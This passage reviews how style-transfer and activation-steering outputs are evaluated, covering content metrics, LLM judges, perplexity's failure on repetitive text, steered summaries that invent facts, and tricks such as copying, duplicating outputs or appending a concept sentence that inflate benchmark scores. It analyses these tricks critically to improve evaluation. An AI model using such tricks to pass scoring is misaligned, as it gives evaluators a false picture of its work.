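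For each source sentence, the new set contains two rewrites. The first changes the style a lot and keeps the content. The second changes the style only a little and stays close to the original wording, but swaps, drops or makes up a detail. Pauli and colleagues wrote 100 of the items by hand, half on sentiment and half on removing toxic language. GPT-4o-mini generated the other 400, where the task is to make headlines catchier, emails more polite, requests more persuasive or slang more formal.

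Three people rated each item for style and content on a scale from 1 to 5. They agreed well about content (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.768, where 1 is complete agreement). The average style score was 4.27, so most rewrites achieved the requested style and differed mainly in whether they kept the content.

One of the handwritten items starts from the headline "President of China lunches with Brazilian President", and the task is to make it more positive. The two rewrites are:

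- "The Great Presidents of China and Brazilian strengthen important ties over lunch."
- "The President of China enjoys lunches with the Brazilian first lady."

The first keeps the event, a lunch between the two presidents, and the second replaces one of the presidents with somebody else. Yet the second contains six of the source's seven words in their exact form, including the phrase "President of China", while the first contains only "of", "China" and "Brazilian". A metric that counts shared words will therefore score the second higher, even though it names the wrong person.

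A strict reader could also object to the first rewrite, because the source doesn't mention strengthening ties. Whether a positive headline implies this is a matter of judgment. But swapping the guest is plainly an error, because a positive tone doesn't require it.

The table gives each metric's Pearson correlation with the human content ratings. The figures for system outputs are averages over five existing datasets, which cover sentiment, formality, simplification, inappropriate arguments, and medical text for experts or lay readers.

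| Metric | How it compares source and rewrite | System outputs | New set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Shared runs of words | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| METEOR | Shared words, stems and synonyms | 0.56 | −0.07 |
| Cosine similarity | Embeddings of whole sentences | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore | Embeddings of tokens in context | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| BLEURT | A network trained on human ratings | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| QuestEval | Answers to questions about both texts | 0.41 | 0.21 |
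| Pauli and colleagues' likelihood score | How well the task explains each token | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Prompted Llama 3 judge | A rating from 1 to 5, given the requested style | 0.64 | 0.82 |

On the system outputs, BERTScore is the best metric and the judge is slightly behind. On the new set, BERTScore is almost useless, METEOR and cosine similarity have no detectable relation to the ratings, and BLEU tends to give the worse rewrite a higher score. For the sentiment items alone, BLEU's correlation is −0.82. The judge does well on all six tasks, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.90.

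The likelihood score is a cheaper way to take the requested change into account. A small language model reads the source with three different instructions: rewrite it in the target style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. For each token of the rewrite, it computes the probability of that token under each instruction, and the score uses the highest of the three:

C = (1/n) Σ log max(p_style, p_paraphrase, p_repeat)

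Here n is the number of tokens in the rewrite. A token lowers the score only if it is unlikely under all three instructions, as "first lady" should be. The eight-billion-parameter version came second on the new set, but its correlation on sentiment was 0.09, indistinguishable from zero.

### Why ordinary test data hid the flaw

Pauli and colleagues suggest that in ordinary system outputs, similarity to the source is correlated with preservation of content. Systems that work well make small changes and keep the meaning, while those that fail produce unrelated text. A metric that only measures how much the text changed will therefore match human ratings of content preservation on these outputs. The new set removes this correlation by including large changes that keep the content and small changes that damage it.

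Lai and colleagues' results support this explanation. All eight of their systems stayed closer to the source wording than the human rewriters did, and Lai and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to copy. Test data from such systems therefore contain few rewrites that change much of the wording but preserve the meaning, which are the cases where similarity is misleading. Human-written rewrites instead contain few serious errors, and on these rewrites Pauli and colleagues found that the judge already had the highest average correlation, at 0.59 against 0.46 for the next best metric.

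BERTScore's 0.11 on the new set shows that its earlier 0.69 depended on the kind of systems that produced the data. Pauli and colleagues designed the new set to defeat similarity metrics, so 0.11 isn't an estimate of how well BERTScore would do on a typical system's outputs. But a metric that did well on older systems could do poorly on a newer language model that rewrites freely, and its scores alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

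The judge's 0.82 also needs some caution. GPT-4o-mini introduced most of the errors on request, and such errors may be easier to spot than the ones systems make by accident. That probably isn't the whole explanation, since the judge also scored 0.80 and 0.72 on the handwritten items. But on the system outputs for sentiment, it scored only 0.36, below BLEU's 0.50, and rewording its prompt lowered its score to as little as 0.17. It is also unclear which model produced these results, since the main text describes a 70-billion-parameter judge and the appendix names an 8-billion-parameter one.

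Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*. They tested metrics for sentiment and detoxification in English, Hindi and Bengali, and found that LLM judges and metrics new to style transfer were more informative than the established ones.

### What should a steered answer preserve?

Without a source text, researchers can compare a steered answer either with the prompt or with the unsteered model's answer, and the two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions.

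AxBench and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* score how relevant the answer is to the prompt. This check is stricter when the prompt determines more of the content. In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, the model writes an abstract for a particular paper, and a judge checks whether the abstract describes that paper. The judge was right on 99.3% of 2,464 test pairs. But an abstract could describe the right paper and still misreport its results.

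Checking whether the output still satisfies the prompt is meaningless when the prompt specifies almost nothing. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) steered the grammatical tense of two models' output. Asked for a random sentence, an unsteered Llama model wrote "The sun is shining brightly in the sky." Steered toward the future tense, it wrote "I'm going to the store to buy some milk." Both sentences satisfy the prompt, but the topic changed from the weather to shopping, which the future tense didn't require. Only a comparison with the unsteered output reveals that change.

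Klerings and colleagues used BERTScore to compare steered and unsteered outputs, including only outputs where the steering had worked. The two were more similar when the task constrained the content. Average similarity was 0.56 for random sentences, 0.69 when the model had to repeat a given sentence, and 0.77 when it had to put one into another tense or aspect.

Pauli and colleagues' criticism of BERTScore applies here too, since the metric doesn't distinguish intended changes from unintended ones. This probably matters less for tense, because changing the tense alters only a few words. If the target were joy or honesty, much of the answer should change, so a score of 0.56 would be hard to interpret.

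Small changes can also be serious. In the repetition task, the model was supposed to repeat "He has thought about this", but when steered toward the past it produced "He had not thought about anything else." The steering worked, but it also added a negation and a new object. Klerings and colleagues note that their four main measures, which cover steering success and broken output, do not detect such changes in content.

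Other papers also use the unsteered output as the reference. *SteeringDiffusion* (2026), on image generators, defines content preservation as the similarity between the steered and unsteered images. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) gives an LLM judge both the unsteered and steered texts, but has it assess only whether the steering succeeded, how strong it was and whether the text is coherent. The same judge could also list any unrequested changes.

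The unsteered answer is a poor reference when it contains the fault that steering is meant to fix. If the unsteered answer hides a security hole, a steered answer that preserves its content hides the hole too. Herbster and colleagues avoid this problem in one of their measurements. They give the unsteered model a system prompt that asks for the desired trait, then compute how likely the steered answer is under the prompted model. As a baseline, they compute the likelihood of the prompted model's own answer.

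Words that the trait calls for should then be fairly likely under the reference, so they count less against the steered answer. Herbster and colleagues use the result to measure how natural the text is. Their approach still resembles Pauli and colleagues' likelihood score, because both measure how likely a word is when a model is told what change was requested.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher steers a model to flatter less. A user pastes in a cover letter for a job at a bakery and asks whether it is ready to send. The letter misspells the bakery's name, and its second paragraph repeats the first. The researcher collects two unsteered answers and one steered answer and compares them detail by detail.

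| Detail | First unsteered answer | Second unsteered answer | Steered answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | "A wonderful letter!" | "You'll charm them!" | "Not ready to send." | The target implies it |
| Repeated paragraph | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Pointed out | The target implies it |
| Misspelled name | Corrected | Corrected | Not mentioned | Side effect |
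| Suggested length | 300 words | 200 words | 250 words | Ordinary variation |
| Bakeries' hiring habits | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "They rarely hire in winter." | Side effect |

A model that flatters less would give a cooler verdict, and it would plausibly also point out a real weakness that the friendlier answers had passed over. The same criticism would be an error if the letter's second paragraph didn't repeat the first, so the judge needs to see the letter as well as the answers. Losing the spelling correction is a side effect, because flattering less is no reason to overlook a mistake. The claim about winter hiring is also a side effect, because nothing in the request called for it.

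An instruction relevance score would miss all of this because the steered answer is clearly about the letter. A plain similarity score would combine the new verdict, the lost correction and the different word count into one number.

With only the first unsteered answer, the researcher could mistake the drop in suggested length from 300 words to 250 for an effect of steering. The second unsteered answer shows that the suggested length varies even without steering, because the model samples its words.

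Two answers are the minimum for seeing this variation, and they measure it only roughly. If the unsteered model corrected the misspelled name only half the time, the pattern in the table (two corrections, then none) would still occur by chance in one case out of eight. The researcher therefore has to repeat the comparison over many prompts. With u₁ and u₂ as the two unsteered answers, s as the steered one and sim as any similarity score, the average of

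sim(u₁, u₂) − sim(u₁, s)

estimates how much steering changed the answers beyond their ordinary variation. The subtraction removes the effect of random sampling but leaves in the change that the researcher asked for, so it can't replace a judge who knows the target.

Answers to the same question can vary little even without steering. *But what is your honest answer?* (2025) uses embeddings to measure how similar answers to the same question are, separately for unsteered and steered answers. On one dataset, the similarity was 0.957 among unsteered answers and 0.959 among steered ones. These figures don't compare steered answers with unsteered ones, but they provide a scale for doing so. On that dataset, a similarity of 0.95 between a steered and an unsteered answer would be close to the ordinary level, while 0.80 would be far below it.

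An LLM judge could fill in the last column of the table if it had the prompt, the three answers and a description of the target. Pauli and colleagues' results suggest that the description would matter. But they tested short rewrites, so their 0.82 may not hold for long answers without a source text. A test of this could adapt their method by pairing strongly steered answers that keep the facts with weakly steered ones that contain a planted error.

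### Removing the randomness

Some researchers avoid random variation instead of measuring it. Like Klerings and colleagues, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token, so any difference between two outputs comes from the steering strength. *From Behavior to Mechanism* also runs the model at a strength of zero to check whether its setup reproduces the original answers. But greedy decoding gives only one answer per prompt, and users of a model that samples its tokens will see many others.

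Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, keep the sampling but use the same randomness twice. Their method relies on a known way of drawing a random token:

next token = the token w with the largest ℓ(w) + g(w)

Here ℓ(w) is the token's logit and g(w) is a random number drawn separately for each token from the Gumbel distribution. Choosing the token with the largest sum selects each token with the probability the model assigns to it. To see what a steered or edited model would have written, Ravfogel and colleagues keep the values of g and replace only the logits. For a text that already exists, they can work backward to values of g that would have produced it.

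In one experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues edited a model's weights so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. In one original sentence, the museum was established in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre. In the counterpart, it was established in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian. The edit implies the new city. The new founder may follow from the model's associations with Rome, since a pope is a more plausible founder there than in Paris, but the edit was not meant to change the date. The researchers leave open whether such extra changes are side effects of the edit or come from associations that the model already had.

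*Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the same technique to student writing. It changes the score a piece of work should receive and reuses the noise, so that the new version stays close to the original.

Matching the noise has limits. Once one word differs, the model continues from a different context, and small differences can grow quickly even with the same noise. The counterpart also depends on the choice of the Gumbel distribution, since other sampling mechanisms would give the same probabilities but pair the original with a different counterpart. Matched noise shows that steering caused a difference, but not whether that difference is larger than the one between two unsteered answers. To measure that, the researcher still needs a second unsteered sample with fresh noise.

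## Is the output still fluent?

Perplexity was first used to evaluate language models. Researchers would have several models predict the same human-written text token by token, and prefer the model that predicted it best. Style transfer researchers instead fixed the model and used it to score new texts. This seemed reasonable, because a trained model should assign a higher probability to "it was too dry" than to "she was it wrong". It also avoided the expense of raters and reference rewrites.

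Krishna and colleagues surveyed 23 style transfer papers in 2020 and found that only 10 had measured fluency, 9 of them with perplexity. They objected to perplexity because it has no upper limit, so one garbled sentence can dominate an average, and because unnatural sentences made of common words often have low perplexity.

Mir and colleagues had already compared perplexity with human judgment in 2019 and found no significant correlation. They instead trained classifiers to tell human-written sentences from a system's rewrites, and counted a rewrite as natural if the classifier labeled it human-written. They also showed raters a source and its rewrite, without revealing which was which, and asked which was more natural. The better classifier agreed with these raters 66% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip, but only 56% of the time with raters who had scored each text separately.

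This is a weak signal. The method also needs a separate classifier for each system, and that classifier may pick up quirks that no reader would notice.

Krishna and colleagues replaced perplexity with a classifier trained on CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or not, and reported the share of outputs it accepted. On the formality task, it accepted 89.7% of the human-written references but only 52.5% and 53.7% of the outputs of two leading systems. But it rejected about a fifth of the human-written references on a task that converts between modern English and Shakespeare's, probably because it treats some of Shakespeare's grammar as errors. This would penalize a system for achieving the target style. The classifier also scores sentences one at a time, so a text that repeats one good sentence ten times would pass.

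### Good scores for nonsense

In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) test how bad a text can be and still get a good perplexity. They study diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it one token at a time. The probability such a model assigns to a text is very hard to compute, so researchers usually measure the perplexity of its samples under an older model, GPT-2 large.

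Franca and Tong wrote four generators that need no training, only counts of common tokens and phrases:

- Top-k draws every token at random from the k most common ones.
- Mirror fills half the text in the same way and then copies that half.
- Periodic lists the k most common tokens in order of frequency and repeats the list until the text is full.
- Phrase bank joins random five-token phrases from a list of common ones.

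The table compares them with real web text and some trained models. Entropy here measures how evenly a text spreads over different tokens. Researchers often report it with perplexity to catch repetitive text, which should have low entropy.

| Source of the text | Perplexity (lower is better) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 5.48 |
| Periodic, 400 tokens | 19.6 | 5.93 |
| Plaid, a diffusion model | 20.7 | 5.32 |
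| A standard token-by-token model | 35.3 | 5.58 |
| Mirror, 5,000 tokens | 40.8 | 5.20 |
| Phrase bank, 5,000 phrases | 60.7 | 4.63 |
| Top-k, 64 tokens | 99.9 | 3.78 |
| MDLM, a diffusion model | 110.5 | 5.64 |

The Periodic text repeats a list of 400 tokens that begins " the. to of and a in", yet its perplexity is better than Plaid's. It also passes the entropy check, because it uses the tokens about equally often. Some shorter lists had even lower perplexities, between 4.73 and 7.14, which is far below real text, and their entropies were in the normal range for trained models. The perplexities are probably low because GPT-2 can predict the rest of the text by copying after one pass through the list.

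The mathematics shows why the score rewards this. If G is the generator, R the scoring model and L the length of the text, then

log perplexity = (1/L) × [H(G) + KL(G‖R)]

H(G), the entropy of the generator's whole output, measures how much its texts vary from one sample to the next. KL(G‖R) measures how far its distribution of texts is from that of the scoring model, R. A generator can therefore improve its score by becoming less varied. The best possible score goes to a generator that always writes the text to which R assigns the highest probability, and it scores better than even a generator whose distribution matches R's exactly. Perplexity doesn't have this problem in its original use, because the text is fixed human writing and the entropy term is the same for every model.

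Franca and Tong recommend replacing the single score with a set of measures. An LLM judge compares pairs of samples for quality, entropy measures variety within and between samples, and further statistics compare the whole collection with human writing. Three of the four judges they tried ranked all four nonsense generators below every trained model. The fourth often rated both texts in a pair as poor and scored the pair as a tie. They also suggest checking that any new metric ranks the nonsense generators last, which steering researchers could easily do for their own fluency scores.

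### Why strong steering leads to repetition

Perplexity can give good scores to repetitive text, which matters a great deal for steering because strong steering often makes a model repeat itself. A common explanation is that steering moves activations outside the region that the later layers have learned to work with. In normal use, activations seem to occupy only this small part of the space of possible values. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that stronger steering pushes them further outside it, where the later layers decode them less reliably. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that a random steering vector almost surely moves activations off the set that the model reaches naturally. But the theorem doesn't cover how far they move from that set, so it doesn't explain why weakly steered text usually reads well.

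Unreliable decoding could produce any sort of bad text, but loops in particular probably come from how language models behave under uncertainty. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that a model without a plausible continuation repeats earlier text, and that once repetition begins, further repetition quickly becomes more likely. Steering may add to the repetition because it typically applies the same vector at every token, which keeps favoring the same words.

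Repetitive text is easy for a scoring model to predict, so perplexity can fall as the text gets worse. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) steered nine small models toward emotions and compared perplexity at a low strength and at ten times that strength. At the higher strength, perplexity fell from 60.5 to 19.6 for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B as its output became repetitive, but rose from 14.9 to about 1,870 for the base version of Llama 3.2 3B. A researcher checking only for a rise in perplexity would have caught the Llama failure but recorded the Gemma failure as an improvement.

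A fall in perplexity isn't a reliable warning either. Perplexity fell even more steeply for the base version of Gemma 2 2B, from 29.8 to 5.0, yet Jeong classes its output as coherent. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) found that perplexity and repetition rose together as a larger share of the tokens were steered. The direction of the change therefore depends on the model and the method, and perplexity alone can't show which kind of failure occurred.

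Counting repeated words is simpler and often works better. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* compares perplexity with the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. The ratio tracked an LLM judge's fluency scores more closely. Perplexity can also be high for fluent text in a complex style, a problem similar to the one the grammar classifier had with Shakespeare.

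Simple counts can also miss fluency problems. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses one detector for immediate loops and very short outputs, and another for loss of vocabulary. At one setting, the steered text kept 95% of the unsteered model's vocabulary variety, but the loop detector flagged 30.6% of the outputs. At another, variety fell to 35% of the unsteered level, but the loop detector flagged nothing because the model was repeating whole phrases in grammatical sentences.

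Another option is to measure the steered model's perplexity on text it didn't write, which is how perplexity was originally used. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) does this with WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. With one vector meant to suppress fabrication, perplexity was 7.99 at strength 0.5, 48.17 at strength 1 and 276 at strength 1.5. Random vectors left it near the baseline. A model can't improve this score by repeating itself, because the text is fixed. But the score measures how well the model predicts encyclopedia prose, and doesn't show whether its own answers are readable.

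### Steered summaries

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, studied how strong steering affects a practical task. They had 13 models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters summarize chats, news articles and scientific papers. They steered the summaries' topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability with difference-of-means vectors, at strengths from −5 to 5.

Without steering, a small Llama model's summary of a news article about rising UK energy bills included the claim that bills had risen 55% in a decade. When the researchers steered the model away from toxicity at a strength of −1.5, the summary began with "positive trends" in families' energy and spending, but soon broke down into phrases such as "the positive and the and the supportive". At −5, it was mostly the word "and". At 5, toward toxicity, it repeated a single swear word.

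Braun and colleagues also had an LLM judge rate summaries from 0 to 1 for fluency and for faithfulness to the source. The table gives averages over 250 summaries. Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences in a text divided by the total number of two-word sequences, so repetitive text scores low.

| Steering strength | Fluency (judge) | Distinct-2 | Faithfulness (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
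| 0 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.37 |

Braun and colleagues read the summaries and report that the model first invents facts that suit the target, then starts to repeat words at higher steering strengths. In the judge's average scores, however, fluency falls sooner than faithfulness. This may be because the judged summaries appear to come from steering for readability, which produced fewer invented facts than steering for sentiment.

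The invented facts are harder to notice than the loops. In an unsteered summary of another article, the airline Finnair faced criticism on social media after the MH17 disaster. In the summary steered toward positive sentiment, Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". This sentence is fluent, and there is little reason to expect a language model to assign "praised" a lower probability than "criticized".

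To measure this, human evaluators counted contradictions between summary and source in 25 news summaries per setting:

| Model and target | Strength −1.5 | Unsteered | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, sentiment | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Llama 1B, readability | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 8B, sentiment | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 8B, readability | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The increase for sentiment on the smaller model is fairly convincing because it appears in both directions. The counts for the larger model are too small to support a strong conclusion on their own. Changing sentiment probably causes more errors because a cheerful summary of bad news has to omit or invent something, while simpler wording can keep the same facts.

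Prompting had almost no effect on the quality of the summaries, but it gave weaker control than steering in the smaller models. Using both together gave the best trade-off between control and quality at moderate strengths. With Gemma 3 12B, steering at a strength of 0.5 with a suitable prompt moved sentiment about as far as steering at 1.5 without one, so the model could be steered at a strength where its text was still sound. The combination helps less at higher strengths. When Braun and colleagues steered a Qwen model toward a topic at strengths above 1, the summaries were less similar to the human-written references with the prompt than without it.

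### Does an LLM judge solve the problem?

An LLM judge can mark repetitive loops as bad writing, which fixes perplexity's worst fault. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* points out that on AxBench, the judge's ratings agree with people's about as well as people's ratings agree with one another. But a single fluency score still covers several different faults, and researchers disagree about which ones to include.

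The judge in *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) gives one rating for unnatural phrasing, grammatical errors and repetition, and ignores coherence with the broader context. The judge in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) also covers grammar and repetition in one rating, but includes logical flow. A rambling answer made of well-written sentences could score well in the first paper and poorly in the second.

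The table below separates four faults. In its made-up examples, a model summarizes an article about a town library that closed on Friday after thirty years. The last two columns are inferences from the evidence above.

| Fault | Example | Likely effect on perplexity | A suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad grammar | "The library close Friday after thirty year." | Rises | Grammar classifier or judge |
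| Repetition | "The library was lovely and lovely and lovely and lovely." | Can fall as the loop continues | Counts of repeated words and phrases |
| Incoherence | "The library closed on Friday. Penguins therefore pay less tax." | Rises, but perhaps only a little | A judge that reads the whole text |
| False statement | "The library reopened on Friday to cheering crowds." | Hardly changes | Comparison with the article |

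A fluency score shouldn't penalize false statements, and *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) tells its fluency judge not to. That is sensible as long as another score measures truth, but none of AxBench's three scores does. The sentence about the library reopening could get full marks on all three if the target were cheerfulness.

Researchers can score the other three faults separately with little extra work. *ELF* (2026), a paper on a diffusion model, has its judge rate grammar, repetition, stray characters, coherence and sensible content on separate scales. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) has a judge decide first whether a steered passage has degenerated, and then in what way. Separate results are more useful than a single fluency score, because a fall from 2 to 1 could mean a few grammatical slips or the start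 of a loop.

A judge that reads one text at a time will still miss when a model's texts are too similar to one another. Franca and Tong found that one judge ranked a diffusion model called CoBit-M third among the 12 trained models, although its samples overlapped with one another about ten times as much as real texts do. A steered model could likewise give nearly the same fluent answer to every prompt. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* checks for this by computing the average embedding similarity between a model's outputs, which requires neither a judge nor human-written references.

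## Can a method score well without doing the task?

Researchers comparing methods usually want to combine the scores for style, content and fluency into one number. If they average each score over all the outputs first, a method can earn its style score on some outputs and its content score on others, without producing any rewrite that does well on both. In 2020 Krishna and colleagues built a program that does only this, and it outscored two leading systems on the formality task.

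### A system that never rewrites

Their naive system returns either the source sentence unchanged or a random sentence from a collection in the target style. For formality, it copies the source 40% of the time, a share they tuned on validation data. Asked to make "The kid is freaking out" more formal, it might return that same sentence or something like "The committee will reconvene on Tuesday."

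The usual way to combine the scores is the geometric mean of the three averages:

GM = (A × S × F)^(1/3)

Here A is the percentage of outputs that a classifier assigns to the target style, S is the average similarity to a human-written rewrite, and F is the percentage that a grammar classifier accepts. The table shows the results for formality. The last column is the replacement Krishna and colleagues proposed.

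| System | Style (A) | Similarity (S) | Fluency (F) | GM | Joint score (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy only | 5.2 | 80.1 | 88.4 | 33.3 | 4.2 |
| Naive system | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 58.9 | 7.3 |
| Unsupervised translation system (2019) | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 20.0 |
| Deep latent sequence model (2020) | 78.0 | 47.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 18.6 |
| Krishna and colleagues' paraphrasing system | 67.7 | 72.5 | 90.4 | 76.3 | 45.5 |

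The geometric means for the naive system and its two rivals are:

- (58.9 × 38.9 × 89.1)^(1/3) = 58.9
- (78.5 × 49.1 × 52.5)^(1/3) = 58.7
- (78.0 × 47.7 × 53.7)^(1/3) = 58.5

About 40% of the naive system's outputs are copies, which score 5.2 for style, so its random sentences must score about 95 to produce the style average of 58.9 in the table. By the same arithmetic, the random sentences score about 11 for similarity and 90 for fluency. Returning only random sentences would give a geometric mean of about 46, and returning only copies gives 33.3. Mixing them raises the geometric mean to 58.9, even though no individual output is better.

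Krishna and colleagues' solution is to combine the scores for each sentence x and only then average over the n sentences in the test set:

J = (1/n) Σ A(x) × S(x) × F(x)

A(x) and F(x) are either 1 or 0, so a sentence in the wrong style scores zero however well it keeps the content, and nearly all the copies do. The random sentences are in the right style but score low because they have little similarity to the source. The naive system's score therefore drops to 7.3, far below the scores of the two real systems.

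GM and J are on different scales because GM takes a cube root and J does not. Without the root, GM is 20.4 for the naive system and 20.2 and 20.0 for the two real systems. Combining the scores sentence by sentence, as J does, therefore lowers the naive system's score by almost two thirds and the real systems' scores by at most 1.4 points.

On the Shakespeare task, the naive system's geometric mean was 51.6, higher than one of the real systems (50.8) but lower than the other (53.5). Its joint score was 4.1, lower than the 7.2 for copying every sentence.

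Only five of the 23 papers in Krishna and colleagues' survey combined the scores, and only three did so for each sentence, using human ratings. Listing three separate averages doesn't solve the problem either, because the naive system's averages look fairly good. It passes the grammar check far more often than the two real systems because people wrote all of its sentences.

The joint score also depends on the quality of the scores it combines. When human raters judged similarity and fluency, the translation system's joint score fell from 20.0 to 7.3 and the latent model's from 18.6 to 10.0, reversing their order. With 150 sentences per system, the reversal could be due to chance, but both drops are large.

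### Untouched copies and borrowed sentences

A method can get the best score on a single metric by copying its input. Pang and Gimpel (2018), in *Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics and Learning Criteria for Non-Parallel Textual Transfer*, measured BLEU between outputs and human rewrites of 1,000 Yelp sentences. The unchanged source sentences scored 31.4, although a classifier labeled only 2.4% of them as having the requested sentiment. Pang later compared this figure with results from five research groups, whose best system scored 22.5.

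Pang suggests that either no system had yet improved on copying or BLEU alone isn't a good measure of style transfer. The accuracy figures support the second explanation. The system that scored 22.5 gave 84.3% of its sentences the right sentiment, so it clearly did something copying doesn't. BLEU rewards copying because people who reverse the sentiment of a review tend to change only a few words.

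Requiring a high style accuracy as well would rule out plain copying, but there is a way around that too. Tikhonov, Shibaev and colleagues (2019), in *Style Transfer for Texts*, took the outputs of their own sentiment systems and improved the scores without rewriting another sentence:

1. Use a classifier inside the system to check the style of every output in a batch.
2. Pick out the outputs that are in the wrong style.
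3. Replace each of them with a duplicate of another output in the batch, choosing the one that has the right style and the highest BLEU overlap with the source.

If the system failed to turn a complaint about a haircut into praise, for example, it might return its successful rewrite of a different haircut review. The replacements raised accuracy to 100%. BLEU between the output and the source changed by less than it varies when the same system is retrained, and BLEU between the output and the human rewrites went up. Tikhonov and colleagues still recommend that benchmarks take BLEU with human rewrites into account, although untouched copies beat every system on that score in Pang's table.

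Scoring each sentence separately wouldn't stop this trick, because it replaces only outputs in the wrong style, which already have a joint score of zero. The duplicate has the right style and usually at least a little similarity to the source, so the joint score can rise but not fall. The naive system's random sentences score about 9 out of 100 this way, and duplicates chosen for their overlap with the source would probably score higher.

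Pang had suggested a stricter formula in 2019, which would catch most of these duplicates if its thresholds were high enough:

G(s) = ([A(s) − t₁]₊ × [B(s) − t₂]₊ × min{[t₃ − C(s)]₊, [C(s) − t₄]₊})^(1/3)

A, B and C are the style accuracy, content similarity and perplexity of sentence s, and [z]₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A loosely related output, with a similarity below t₂, scores zero. The last factor is zero when perplexity is very high or suspiciously low, and the low cutoff would catch some repetitive text.

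The thresholds would come from pairs of rewrites in which people had picked the better one. Pang recommends learning them separately for each dataset, because style scores may range from 0.4 to 0.6 on one dataset and from 0.8 to 0.9 on another. Pang reports no results for the proposed formula.

### AxBench combines the scores for each response

AxBench avoids this fault, because its harmonic mean combines the concept, instruct and fluency scores (C, I and F) of each response before any averaging:

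HM = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any score is 0

Jin and colleagues use the same scoring and report some individual results. In one example, the concept was numbers and their formatting, and an unsteered model gave sensible advice on caring for a wooden table. It scored 0 for concept, 2 for instruct and 1 for fluency, so its combined score was 0. The answer from their own method scored 2, 2 and 1, which gives 1.5.

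This rule guards against a steering version of the naive system. Half of that system's responses would be about the concept and ignore the instruction, and the other half would be ordinary answers that ignore the concept.

| Responses | Concept | Instruct | Fluency | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Second half | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Combining the averages would give 3 / (1/1 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.2, which is higher than the best score in Jin and colleagues' main comparison, 1.185. Combining the scores for each response would give 0, which is correct because no response did what was asked.

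Readers can easily make the same mistake by recomputing a combined score from a paper's three published averages. The result will be either correct or too high, because the harmonic mean is concave, so the harmonic mean of the averages is never lower than the average of the harmonic means.

### Adding a sentence about the concept

Some tricks let a single response score well on all three measures, so no method of averaging the scores can detect them. In style transfer, a system could copy the source unchanged and add a few words in the target style. The equivalent in steering is an ordinary answer with one sentence about the concept added at the end.

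Suppose the instruction is to explain how to care for a wooden table, and the concept is references to rental services and associated equipment. The method returns the unsteered model's answer and adds the sentence "Rental services also offer equipment such as forklifts." Wu and colleagues' rubrics don't require a lower rating on any of the three scores for including a sentence about forklifts in an answer about furniture.

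If the judge gave this answer only 1 for concept, and the same scores for instruct (2) and fluency (1) as the unsteered answer about the table, the combined score would be 1.2, again higher than every average in Jin and colleagues' comparison. This is an inference from the rubrics, and how often the trick works would depend on the judge.

Jin and colleagues' examples suggest that the judge accepts some passing references to the concept and rejects others. In the answer about the table, a prompted model compared keeping the table clean to the precise digits of a number, and scored 0 for concept. In another example, the concept was phrases about time and the task was a business proposal. Their method produced a letter with phrases such as "over the years", and scored 1.

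A third example is closer to a real failure. The concept was numerical references, and the question was why people can see the stars in the countryside but not in the city. The steered answer cited $1,200 of environmental damage and suggested that rural areas might show 75 stars, when thousands are visible to the naked eye under a dark sky. It scored 1.2, while the unsteered model's sound explanation of light pollution scored 0. The unsteered answer did fail at the task, since the concept calls for numbers, but the steered answer's score came partly from wrong numbers.

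Whether adding a sentence counts as cheating depends on the target. Mentioning a topic can be enough to satisfy a request for that topic, but a text doesn't take on a tone or disposition just by mentioning it.

A method that inserts the concept where it doesn't belong does much what AxBench's own prompting baseline was instructed to do. For the question about the table, the baseline's prompt told the model to refer to numbers and their formatting even if the response seemed unrelated to them.

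### A scale with three points

Since each judge score is 0, 1 or 2, the combined score of a response can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. The steps between these values are uneven. For a response with an instruct score of 2 and a fluency score of 1, raising the concept score from 0 to 1 increases the combined score from 0 to 1.2. Raising the concept score from 1 to 2 adds only 0.3.

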